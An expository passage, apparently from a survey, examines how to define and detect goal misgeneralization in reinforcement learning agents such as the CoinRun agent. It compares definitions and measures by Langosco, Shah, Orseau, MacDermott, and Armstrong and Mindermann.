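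In CoinRun, "go right, and jump when something is in the way" is a rule about what lies ahead, much like the rules in the gridworld's device list. Orseau and colleagues include a similar case, a triangle that turns whenever it meets a wall. It was better described as a device (a score of 20.1) than as an agent (45.6), even though it may seem to want to avoid walls. With suitable devices on the list, the CoinRun agent might also be classified as a device, and its failure would then not satisfy the definition that Langosco and colleagues wrote for it. The maze agent that goes to the upper right corner is a safer example of an agent with a goal, since it has to take different turns in different mazes.

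The result also depends on which goals are on the list. Orseau and colleagues steered the triangle towards one balloon and then, before it arrived, towards another. The path scored 92.1 when modelled as an agent with one fixed goal, worse than the 64.5 it scored when modelled as a device. When they allowed agents to switch goals midway, the agent score improved to 30.3, and the test classified the triangle as an agent. Langosco and colleagues did not allow switching in their gridworld test. Under those settings, an agent that collects one key after another, as in Keys and Chests, could look like a device unless "collect keys" were on the list.

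*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves that every system behaves optimally for some combination of goal and beliefs, though possibly a trivial one. A test for having a goal can therefore exclude some systems only if it rules out or penalizes some goals.

### One goal, or a new one each time?

The definition scores each trajectory separately, so it doesn't require the agent to have the same goal in all of them. For example, a policy could pick a random square at the start of each episode and take the shortest route there. Each path would look like an agent's and the average reward would be low, so the policy would meet the definition, even though no single proxy goal would explain its behaviour across episodes.

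Armstrong and colleagues give a stricter definition in their CoinRun paper, which requires a single alternative reward function R′ that the agent approximately maximizes in both the training and test environments. Maximizing R′ must lead to the same behaviour as maximizing the true reward R in training, but to different behaviour in the test. The policy with random destinations does not meet this definition, and neither would an agent that adopted a new goal only after the shift, even if it pursued that goal with great skill.

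Their formula is also looser because it places no limits on R′. Suppose an agent plays perfectly in training and always makes the same move in the same situation, but walks into the first pit of every test level. A trivial R′ that rewards the agent for whatever it does satisfies all the conditions. The formula therefore does not exclude this capability failure, although the text introducing it requires the agent to "continue to act capably". Langosco and colleagues exclude such failures with the device mixture. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid the problem by specifying the proxy goal in advance.

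One can also check trained networks for consistency without knowing their goals. Brown and Young did this with the agents that chose between pairs of objects in small mazes. For each agent, they gave each of the 24 objects a single score and modelled the probability of choosing one object over another as a function of the difference between their scores. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. The scores correctly predicted, for 89.73% of the held-out pairs, which object the agent would choose more often, compared with 50% for guessing.

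Training didn't require the agents to choose consistently. They had learned to reach one type of object at a time, and could have chosen erratically between unfamiliar ones. The result is evidence that preferences in real networks can be consistent across situations. It doesn't settle whether these networks are agents or devices in Orseau and colleagues' sense, because a simple rule such as "approach whatever looks most like a cross" would also produce consistent choices.

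### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a graded score. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the degree to which the hypothesis that a system is optimizing a given utility function predicts its actions better than chance. (A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, as a reward function does.)

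Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The utility function is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the decision to explain (which way the mouse goes) and the outcome it might be aiming at (whether it gets the cheese).
2. For every average utility that a mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. "Most random" means having the highest entropy, so that the model assumes nothing about the mouse beyond how well it does. In this example, the policies range from always approaching the cheese to always avoiding it.
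3. Pick the policy from this set that best predicts the real mouse. Here it is the one that approaches the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log probability it gives to the mouse's actions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
4. Subtract the score for guessing at random, which is ln ½ = −0.69. The result is 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that ignores the cheese scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from it also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because failing every time is not accidental either, but they mention that the score could be given a negative sign in such cases.

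In longer tasks, a number called the rationality parameter controls how strongly the model policy favours better actions. The algorithm adjusts this number until the model policy's average utility matches the real system's. If the utility function is unknown, the algorithm also searches a class of functions, such as those a neural network can represent, for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour.

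MEG improves on the 2018 method by measuring how goal-directed a system is, instead of the probability that it belongs to one of two classes, and the observer doesn't have to draw up a list of devices. Its model of mistakes is also more realistic. In Orseau and colleagues' model, an agent that errs is as likely to step off a cliff as to take a harmless detour, whereas under MEG, mistakes that lose more utility are less likely. Multiplying the utility function by a constant doesn't change the MEG score, but with a standard technique from inverse reinforcement learning, doubling all the utilities would have made the mouse look more goal-directed.

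Without devices, MEG cannot attribute behaviour to a simple habit. An agent that makes ten uniquely optimal moves in a straight line gets the maximum score of 10 × ln 4, or 13.9, because the comparison does not include the rule "keep going right". The outcomes also need to be chosen carefully, because any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score if the outcomes include its own actions and the class of utility functions is rich enough. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful.

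MEG also depends on the situations in which one measures it, and in ordinary CoinRun levels it could not distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. Citing experiments by Langosco and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues suggest that scoring a system across changes to its environment might separate its true goals from those that merely correlate with them, but they leave this to future work.

The score only partly separates pursuit of a goal from competence. Step 2 makes some allowance for incompetence because the set of policies covers every level of success. A clumsy agent can therefore have a positive score, but a lower one than a skilled agent with the same goal. For example, the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time might want it as much as the perfect mouse but have a worse sense of smell.

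MacDermott and colleagues found that this effect can be large in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where the agent has to reach a corner without going over a cliff, while a wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. The optimal policy had a MEG score of 37.8 with respect to the true reward. A policy with the same goal that took a random action 10% of the time scored 2.4, and one that did so half the time scored 0.20. The drop is probably so steep because, under MEG's model of mistakes, an agent that cares about the cliff is unlikely to make careless moves beside it.

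The score can also change while competence stays perfect. Enlarging the target from one square to three lowered the optimal policy's score from 37.8 to 16.8, because more policies do well at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When the utility function was unknown, the scores stayed between 32 and 36, because the policies were heading for the nearest target squares and the search could find a narrower goal that described this behaviour.

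MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG should be understood as measuring evidence of goal-directedness, and that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of a goal. This is a serious limitation when an agent fails after a distribution shift, because a low score could mean that the agent has no goal, that it has a goal nobody thought to test for, or that it is pursuing the expected goal badly. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object to this mixing of aim and ability. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the MEG paper, later worked on a measure that takes an agent's capabilities into account, published in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025).

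## Does an agent that ignores the coin still have the ability to collect it?

Shah and colleagues define capability so that an agent can have an ability it never uses. On their definition, a model is capable of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there would be quick compared with training a model from scratch. Tuning might mean fine-tuning (further training on a small amount of data) or, for a language model, rewording the prompt. If brief training on levels with misplaced coins would turn the CoinRun agent into a good coin collector, then the agent that ran past the coin already had the ability to collect it. Shah and colleagues call the definition provisional and hope someone will find a better one.

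They treat a goal as a task that the model's behaviour already accomplishes without tuning. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of what the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is not consistent with that goal and is consistent with some other goal.

### Where the two definitions disagree

The definition by Langosco and colleagues requires only low reward and goal-directed behaviour, not that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal. Suppose the coin in the test levels is behind a door that opens when the character stands on a switch, and no training level had a switch. An agent that runs skilfully to the right-hand end meets their definition. But if it would take almost as long as an untrained agent to learn about switches, Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure.

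The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. An agent that just follows a rule such as "go right and jump over obstacles" falls outside Langosco and colleagues' definition. But it might still learn to collect coins very quickly, and its behaviour is consistent with getting to the end of the level. The rival definition requires nothing more.

| Behaviour after the shift | Effect of a little tuning | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
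|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wrong place, as an agent would | Does the intended task well | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization |
| Heads for the wrong place, as an agent would | Hardly any | Goal misgeneralization | Capability failure |
| Gets to the wrong place by a simple habit | Does the intended task well | Not goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization |
| Gets stuck | Does the intended task well | Not goal misgeneralization | Not goal misgeneralization, though "capable" |

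The last row is a difficult case for the quick-tuning definition. The sphere-visiting agent got stuck when Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down, and they present this as their example of a capability failure. But a network that can already navigate might adapt to an inverted view much faster than a new network could learn the whole task. If so, the agent was capable by their definition even while it was stuck.

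The researchers didn't tune the agent to test whether it had the ability. They chose examples by looking for capabilities that a model "visibly retains", which is a different test. They list two capabilities for the same agent when it follows a partner in the wrong order, getting around the environment and imitating another agent. The intended behaviour was to notice the penalties and explore until it found the right order. Exploration isn't on the list, so it's unclear whether the example meets their own definition.

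### A flight-booking assistant

Shah and colleagues work through one case in which every term has an exact meaning. An assistant learns from Alice's past choices how to book flights for her. It scores each option with a weighted sum of three features: the cost, the number of stops, and whether any part of the journey is at night. It then books the option with the highest score.

Alice's real weights are [−1, −5, −3], in that order, so she dislikes expense, stops and night flights. In the two training examples, she chose as follows:

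| Options (cost, stops, night) | Alice's choice |
|---|---|
| (7, 0, yes), (4, 1, yes), (8, 1, no) | (7, 0, yes) |
| (8, 0, yes), (5, 1, yes), (7, 1, no) | (8, 0, yes) |

The assistant happens to learn the weights [1, −5, 2]. On the first list, these give totals of 9, 1 and 3, so it makes the same choice as Alice, whose own totals are −10, −12 and −13. It agrees with her on the second list too. Writing c, s and n for the three weights, the examples only require that

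s ≤ 3c, s ≤ n − c and s ≤ n + c.

A strong enough dislike of stops satisfies all three, whatever the signs of the other weights. Now suppose every option is non-stop, and Alice can pay 4 or 6 for a day flight or 9 for a night flight. Her totals are −4, −6 and −12, and the assistant's are 4, 6 and 11, so the assistant books the night flight, which she likes least.

What the assistant is capable of depends on what counts as quick tuning. Shah and colleagues call this "a thorny question" and assume that anyone tuning the assistant can set the three weights directly. It is then capable of booking the most expensive flight, with weights [1, 0, 0], and of booking what Alice wants, with [−1, −5, −3]. It isn't capable of finding the journey with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for that. It also couldn't reliably pick a mid-priced flight from options that are otherwise alike.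 It has access to every price, but a weighted total favours either the cheapest or the most expensive flight.

The assistant can pursue the intended goal but competently pursues another, so this is goal misgeneralization. The classification is clear because the designers separated what the assistant can perceive (the features) from what it prefers (the weights). In a neural network, however, fine-tuning can change both at once.

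### How quick is quick?

The definition sets no threshold for the number of training steps, which depends on what feedback the agent gets. Another experiment by Shah and colleagues, Tree Gridworld, shows the difficulty. The agent earns a point for each tree it chops down and never stops learning. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing, so the best policy is to chop sparingly when they are scarce. As the agent gets better at chopping, it clears nearly all the trees and then earns almost nothing for a long time before it learns to chop sparingly.

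Shah and colleagues interpret the clearing of the trees as goal misgeneralization and credit the agent with the ability to chop at a given speed. The agent took many steps to learn restraint, but the delay may reflect a shortage of reward more than the amount it had to learn, since a grid with hardly any trees gives the agent hardly any reward to learn from. The number of steps is therefore uncertain evidence that the agent lacked the ability. A CoinRun agent would be less short of reward, since it sometimes runs into a misplaced coin by accident.

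Comparison with learning from scratch also makes the test rather easy to pass. Suppose an untrained agent needs 100 million steps to become good at collecting misplaced coins, and the agent that ignores coins needs 5 million. An agent trained to run to the right in levels without any coins might also need 5 million, because it too can already run, jump and avoid monsters. The saving would then be evidence only of those skills. It would be better to compare the two trained agents. If the agent that ignores coins needed only 1 million steps and the other needed 5 million, training with coins at the end of the level would have left it with something useful.

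In a comment on *2-D Robustness*, William_S suggested counting the training steps a fresh system needs to match an agent's performance on its inferred goal. This also measures ability by the amount of training required, but it measures a different ability. For CoinRun, it would measure how hard it is to run to the end of a level as well as the agent does, so an agent could score highly while being hopeless at collecting coins. William_S meant the count for comparing systems, which needs no threshold. William_S also considered training the fresh system to imitate the agent, which avoids having to infer a reward function. It is then hard to know when the imitator has become as competent as the original, and William_S wondered whether a discriminator, a network trained to tell the two apart, could be used to decide this.

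Nobody appears to have run the direct test, fine-tuning an agent that ignores coins and comparing its progress with a fresh agent's. Langosco and colleagues used a few levels with randomly placed coins, but included them in training from the start. Brown and Young ran the closest experiment. They trained maze agents to reach one object, then retrained copies of them to reach another, producing 96 retrained agents. Both stages lasted 3 million steps, so the comparison doesn't measure learning speed, but it does show what happens to the old goal.

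Agents partly kept their old goal after retraining. They still valued features of the first object, even those the second lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more, and valued the new object's other feature much less than they would have otherwise.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises these until the target's value reaches a fixed level, about 1.43 in the version they fitted to all their agents. If all features start at zero and are equally easy to learn, a simplification of their fitted model, training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" 0.72 each. When retraining on a red ring begins, the ring is already worth 0.72 because it is red, and the missing 0.72 is split equally between "red" and "ring". This leaves red at 1.07, cross at 0.72 and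 ring at 0.36. The agent now reaches red rings reliably, but a red cross is worth 1.79 to it and a red ring only 1.43.

A CoinRun agent that passed the tuning test might likewise collect coins in the tuning levels and still be drawn to the right-hand end elsewhere. This would not count against its ability to collect coins, but it is a reason not to take successful tuning as proof that the goal has changed. (Brown and Young used one random seed per agent and one kind of network.)

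### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning can succeed because the model already had the ability or because the new data taught it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that neither accuracy nor the number of examples reliably distinguishes these cases. A hidden ability and a missing one can look the same before fine-tuning, and performance can improve with more data in either case. Donoway and colleagues propose measuring, in bits, how much the model learns from the data.

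Let ℓᵢ be the model's loss on the i-th example just before it trains on that example. Measured in bits, this is how badly the right answer surprises it. Let L be the finished model's average loss on new examples. For n examples, the excess description length is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL.

Suppose two models each train on 1,000 examples, and both go from a loss of 2 bits to a loss of 0.2. The first model's loss drops after 5 examples and the second's after 500. Their EDLs are 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits and 500 × 1.8 = 900 bits, although tests before and after training would show no difference between the two models. The first model probably needed only to be shown which of its abilities to use.

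Donoway and colleagues use toy models to explain why such cases look different. A learner choosing among 1,000 rules it already has is uncertain by about 10 bits, and one example that fits only one rule removes all of that uncertainty. A new ability may instead have many parts. If it requires ten equally common concepts, a learner needs about 29 random examples on average to see all ten, and it can't do the whole task until it has. Rapid early improvement can also be misleading, because a model may be learning the format of the answers before it gets any better at the questions.

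The measure needs labelled examples, so applying it to CoinRun would require recordings of someone collecting misplaced coins, with the player's moves as the labels. Its result also depends on the training algorithm. It gives an amount of information, but no threshold for deciding whether training revealed an existing ability or taught a new one.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw the line between elicitation and creation at what a model can practically produce before the extra training. "Possible" is too weak a standard because language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any text. Their "accessible support" contains the behaviours that a model can produce within a limited budget of sampling, search and further training. Training that makes one of these behaviours more common is elicitation, and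 training that adds a new behaviour to the set is creation.

A sudden improvement is no evidence of creation on this account. Many training methods reward good behaviour but penalize departures from the original model, with a number β setting the strength of the penalty. For two behaviours a and b with original probabilities p₀ and rewards R, the best trade-off gives new probabilities q that satisfy

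ln(q(a)/q(b)) = ln(p₀(a)/p₀(b)) + (R(a) − R(b))/β.

Suppose an agent heads for the coin in one level in 1,000 and for the wall in all the others. If the coin had a reward advantage of 5β, the agent would go for it about 13% of the time, and with an advantage of 9β, about 89%. A fairly small increase in the reward advantage makes the behaviour dominant, though the agent could produce it all along.

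Whether an agent "could" do something still depends on the budget. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 attempts is unlikely to appear in ten attempts but easy to find in 10,000. Li and Liu accept this and define accessible support relative to the model, the sampling method, the way of evaluating results and the computing budget. Any claim about the CoinRun agent's ability to collect coins would likewise have to specify the amount and kind of tuning.

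### What if the agent doesn't recognise the coin?

The hardest case for any of these tests is an agent that treats the coin as part of the background. Langosco and colleagues write that an agent trained with a fixed coin "might not recognize the coin" elsewhere. They have some evidence for this from the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training. On 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, the critic's estimates were about the same with and without a coin. But the network might still detect the coin without using it in the estimate, and the agent's path did change slightly depending on whether a coin was visible.

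One can argue that failing to recognize a coin is a failure of capability. Collecting coins requires finding them, so an agent that can't pick out a coin is missing part of the skill, just as it would be if it couldn't jump. In the flight example, the assistant was incapable of a task when it lacked a feature, but was still capable of it when it only had a wrong weight. An agent that can't detect coins resembles the assistant with the missing feature.

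The opposite argument is that the agent can't recognise the coin because of its goal. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent heading there had no need to look for it. Langosco and colleagues' account of the distinction supports this reading, since they say that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward function. A monster or a pit affects what the character can do next, whereas the coin only gives the reward and ends the level. An agent that knows everything about CoinRun except what coins are for has therefore misunderstood the reward.

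For CoinRun, the second argument seems stronger. If the agent never learned to detect coins, the shift took nothing away from it, so "lost capability" is a poor description. The description would be accurate if the agent had learned to recognise a coin only beside the end wall. But the argument relies on the coin having no role apart from the reward. A key in Keys and Chests also determines which chests the agent can open, so an agent that failed to recognise keys would misunderstand both the environment and what leads to reward.

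Under the quick-tuning definition, the dispute is about how much tuning the agent needs before it collects the coin. Tuning has to connect coin detection to the agent's movements, and if the network doesn't already detect coins, it has to learn that too. But a small bright object may be so easy to learn to detect that tuning is quick in both cases, and then the agent would count as capable even if it couldn't detect coins beforehand.

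Image classifiers make the problem worse. Shah and colleagues suggest that several well-known classifier failures are cases of goal misgeneralization:

- A system for diagnosing skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture.
- A system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays was more likely to report it for images from hospitals with sicker patients.
- A classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies called an animal a wolf whenever there was snow, because its trainers had deliberately used only wolf pictures with snow in them.

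They describe the misgeneralized goals as detecting rulers, hospitals and snow. For each, they list the same capability, "image feature detection", which every working image classifier has. Their definition also requires that the system could quickly learn the intended task. A network that relies on rulers may know very little about tumours, and would then have to learn to diagnose them more or less from scratch. The examples don't show which of the failing classifiers meet this requirement.

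An agent in a game makes dozens of moves on the way to the wrong place, and an observer can judge its skill from those. A classifier gives only a label, so when the label is wrong, there is no other behavior from which to judge its skill. For this reason, Langosco and colleagues say it is difficult to tell capability failures from goal failures in supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples. They mention adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. These mistakes could be plain errors, or the classifier could be responding correctly to patterns that predict the label in its training data but that people don't notice or care about.

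### Misjudging what is within reach

Even when an agent explicitly chooses a target, one fault can affect both its competence and its goal. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that plan by generating possible future states and picking one to aim for. Some of these states can never be reached, and others can't be reached from the agent's current state. In a maze with a sword and a shield to pick up, for example, an agent that already holds the sword can't get to a state in which it has only the shield. With one planning method, about 3% of the generated targets could never be reached and about 5% couldn't be reached from the agent's current state.

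An agent may pursue an unreachable target if it wrongly believes the target is feasible. Zhao points out that judging a target takes capability, because the agent has to work out whether and how it could get there. The judgment also determines which targets the agent prefers, so better judgment should reduce goal misgeneralization as well as capability failures. Zhao added a component that estimates whether a target is reachable, trained it on both reachable and unreachable targets, and let the agents reject targets it rated infeasible. This significantly improved performance in several kinds of planning agents. Zhao did not classify the remaining failures as capability or goal failures, so the claim that both decrease rests on Zhao's argument.

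The same fault could produce the behaviour seen in CoinRun. An agent that plans and has the coin as its goal might wrongly judge that the coin's ledge is too high to reach. It would then skip the coin and run on to the end of the level. It would look indifferent to coins, although its only mistake was about how high it can jump.

### A goal that shifts by degrees

In Monster Gridworld, the agent is more clearly able to do the intended task, but its goal is harder to identify. Shah and colleagues placed an agent on a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for collecting an apple and loses 1 point for colliding with a monster. If it has a shield, the collision instead destroys both the monster and the shield. Shields earn no points. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

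Some agents were trained on episodes of 25 steps and tested on episodes of 200. Monsters are almost always present for the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does well in training. Later in a long episode, the agent has often destroyed all the monsters, and shields are useless. The agents trained on 25 steps kept collecting them and got fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200, picking up shields about as often as an agent moving at random once the monsters were gone.

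This change in behaviour did not require a new kind of reward. Even in the short episodes, the agents got points for apples and never for shields, so they had the information to tell the two apart. They also collected some apples after the monsters had gone, so it is hard to say they were incapable of it. Shah and colleagues place the agents' goal in the middle of a spectrum from "prefer shields when there are monsters" to "always prefer shields".

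A position in the middle of the spectrum fits poorly with a definition under which behaviour is either consistent with a goal or not. The agents pursued neither of the goals at the ends especially well. One could say that their goal gave shields a fixed value lower than that of apples, or that they had the right goal but were slow to notice that the monsters had gone, which would again be a problem of recognition.

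The published curves don't show which of these descriptions is correct, because they average eight training runs with 100 episodes each. Eight agents with mildly distorted goals could produce the same curve as a group in which some always preferred shields and the others had learned the intended goal.

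## Can behaviour alone determine both the capability and the goal?

Behaviour alone cannot determine both an agent's capability and its goal, even if an observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. The agents that kept collecting shields in Monster Gridworld might have valued apples too little or been slow to notice that the monsters had gone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour cannot settle such questions for any agent, because any behaviour fits any goal if the observer may assume suitable mistakes. They were writing about people, but the proof holds for any policy.

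### A planner for every reward

Armstrong and Mindermann divide the explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which corresponds to the agent's goal, and a planner, which corresponds to its capability. The reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and errors. The pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

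For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof is to let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Watching the agent therefore excludes no goal, and excludes only those planners that could never produce π.

Suppose a character in a platform game faces either open ground or a pit, and can run or jump. Its policy is to run on open ground and jump at a pit. At least three pairs of capability and goal are compatible with this policy.

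| State and action | Part of the policy? | Zero reward | Reward for following the policy | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground, run | Yes | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Open ground, jump | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pit, run | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pit, jump | Yes | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The zero reward goes with an indifferent planner, which returns this policy whatever the reward. The reward for following the policy goes with a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The negative of that reward goes with an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

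These pairs imply completely different things about how competent the character is. With the greedy planner, it never misses any reward. With the anti-greedy planner, it gets −1 at every step when the other action would have given 0. With zero reward, no policy is better than any other, so the character can't be called competent or incompetent.

The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to act on an inferred goal. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals, which shows that every policy has some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose under any reward function. That reward function remains possible because observation has not ruled out any.

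### Does the simplest explanation win?

The three pairs look contrived, and the usual way to rule out contrived explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann find that this doesn't help when they measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

Take the simplest pair (p, R) that is compatible with π, whatever it may be. A program that describes this pair needs only a short addition to compute π, since it just has to apply p to R. A few more lines turn π into the reward for following π, and the greedy planner is also short to write. Writing K for complexity, p_g for the greedy planner and R_π for the reward for following π, this gives

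K(p_g, R_π) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is the length of the additions. The same reasoning works for the other two contrived pairs. The true pair may be simpler than they are, but by no more than c.

Any compatible pair of planner and goal contains all the information in the trained agent's policy, because the planner has to reproduce everything the agent does, including its particular mistakes. The description "it wants to reach the end of the level and plays well" is much shorter than a list of moves, but it is not a compatible pair because it leaves out those mistakes.

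Simplicity cannot even settle whether the agent likes or dislikes its apparent goal. If a planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the agent's behaviour, then so are the reversed reward function and a planner that reverses it back before planning. These reversals add very little to the program, so an agent that wants to reach the end of the level and is good at it is about as simple to describe as one that wants to avoid the end and is equally bad at avoiding it.

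Two steps of the argument are only semi-formal. One concerns the size of c, which depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the program for the true pair is the single character "0" and the program for every other pair is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which c is small, but how to define "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem.

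The other claim is that the true pair is more complex than the contrived ones. The inequality allows a near tie, so Armstrong and Mindermann offer this stronger claim as a conjecture. They argue that a full account of a person's biases would need a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgments of what is rational also differ between cultures, and a person may change their mind about them. These reasons for thinking that human planners are complicated don't carry over to a network that plays CoinRun, whose mistakes may be much simpler. For such an agent, the argument supports only a near tie, but that is enough to prevent us from identifying the goal by choosing the simplest pair.

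### Ambiguities that more environments can and cannot remove

The same behaviour can fit several reward functions. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons for this in agents that act optimally.

Representational unidentifiability arises because different reward functions can express the same preferences. Adding the same constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes no decision. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states express the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The category also includes the constant reward function, for which every policy is optimal. Apart from that special case, this ambiguity leaves no substantive uncertainty about the agent's goal.

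Experimental unidentifiability means that the observer hasn't yet seen the agent in an environment where two different goals call for different behaviour. Amin and Singh describe an agent that always takes the shortest route to square x in a grid. It might also value a square y that it passes on some of these routes. Rearranging the walls can reveal this, for example if the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 and x at least 11 steps away.

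They prove that an experimenter with full control over where each action leads can remove this ambiguity completely. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states to find the ones it values most and least. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. The odds at which it switches from one option to the other give the state's value. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, because each environment can test many states at once.

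Langosco and colleagues point out that CoinRun's training levels are a case of experimental unidentifiability. Experiments such as moving the coin resolve this, but the method assumes that the agent is optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann add a third kind of ambiguity, which appears when the agent may be making mistakes. Testing in more environments doesn't necessarily remove it, because a complete record of what an agent does in a thousand environments is still a policy, and the theorem applies to that policy too.

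### Good at going right, or bad at fetching coins?

Two accounts fit the CoinRun agent's behaviour. The agent may have the goal of reaching the right-hand end and be good at getting there. Or it may have the goal of getting the coin and be good at running and jumping, but always act as though the coin were at the right-hand end. Both accounts predict the same moves in every level, including those where the coin is invisible. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agent carried on through it all 114 times it reached the wall. An agent that always looked for the coin further to the right would have done the same. Moving the coin exposes goal misgeneralization on the first account and a capability failure on the second.

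Both accounts require the agent to make a mistake, though most people will prefer the first because the mistake in the second is oddly specific. Touching the coin ends the level, so an agent that wanted to get to the right-hand end should steer around a coin in its way. The agent that Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues tested did not, and touched the coin slightly more often than their random policy did. One can explain this as a lack of skill, because the agent never learned that touching a coin ends the level. Or one can change the goal to "move rightward now, whatever happens later", which makes the behaviour look flawless. Each such change brings the goal closer to "do what the policy does", the reward function in the greedy pair.

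### Does reinforcement learning supply the split?

Langosco and colleagues write that reinforcement learning allows a formal distinction between capabilities, which concern the environment's dynamics (the rules for how actions change the state), and goals, which concern the reward function. A reinforcement learning problem does specify the dynamics and the reward function separately, but both are part of the task description. The trained policy only maps observations to actions, and no part of it is labelled as a capability or a goal.

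Suppose an agent runs past a coin on a high ledge, and the detour to get it would take time worth 2 points. The agent might value the coin at 10 points but believe the jump has only a 10% chance of success. Or it might value the coin at 1 point and be certain of making the jump. Either way, it expects to gain 1 point from the coin, which is less than the time is worth, so it runs on. In the first case it has misjudged the dynamics, and in the second it has the wrong reward. A level with the coin on the ground would separate the two cases, but only for an observer who assumes that the agent correctly judges its chance of reaching a coin there.

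An agent can also be skilled without knowing the dynamics of its environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an optimal agent that looks only one step ahead does not need to have learned how its actions change the world. The character that runs on open ground and jumps at pits is such an agent if its planner is greedy. It plays perfectly by its own reward function, but its behaviour is not evidence that it understands what a pit does.

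The correspondence is still useful for designing tests, since an experimenter can change the dynamics and leave the reward alone, or the reverse. But it doesn't let us determine an agent's capability and goal from its policy. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition relies instead on assumptions about planners and goals.

### The assumptions behind the experiments

In the discussion of Mikulik's post on two-dimensional robustness, a reader asked why two axes are better than one if a policy cannot be divided into a planner and a reward function. The reply was that the theorem rules out this division only in the absence of additional assumptions, and people routinely have additional information. They can often tell whether someone is failing through incompetence or because they want something else, and researchers can run experiments with fine-tuning or prompting.

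Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people make such judgments about each other and that the judgments often match. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These beliefs cannot come from observation alone. They may be less reliable for neural networks, since people have had far more practice with other people.

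Fine-tuning is a good answer to the theorem, but it relies on more than behaviour, because two networks that compute exactly the same policy could still respond differently to further training. Quick fine-tuning is therefore extra evidence about the network, as is what we learn from examining its internal workings, and each kind of evidence requires its own assumptions.

Langosco and colleagues make the assumptions of their gridworld test explicit. Every goal is a single square, and the only planner acts optimally apart from random errors. The devices are in effect indifferent planners, since they follow a fixed rule whatever the reward. The test does not include anti-greedy planners or planners that make systematic mistakes.

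Leaving out systematic mistakes can decide the verdict. Suppose an agent makes ten moves to the right, towards the old position of the goal, although the goal is now on the left. If the agent wants the new position, every move has to be a random error. With four possible moves and an error rate e that could be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of this path is

∫₀¹ (e/4)¹⁰ de ≈ 1 in 11.5 million.

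The path has a probability of about 0.12 if the agent wants to reach the old position. It has the same probability if the agent wants to reach the goal wherever it is, wrongly believes it is in the old position, and makes random errors at the same unknown rate. If that planner were on the list, the path would not show whether the agent has the wrong goal or a wrong belief about where the goal is.

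The other studies make similar assumptions less formally. When experimenters count how often an agent reaches a corner or the end of a level, they assume that an agent that crosses difficult terrain and arrives somewhere was trying to get there. They also consider only goals that people would think of, such as a coin, a wall, a corner or a colour. Langosco and colleagues accept that other objectives might explain the behaviour, and think it is enough to show that a plausible proxy exists.

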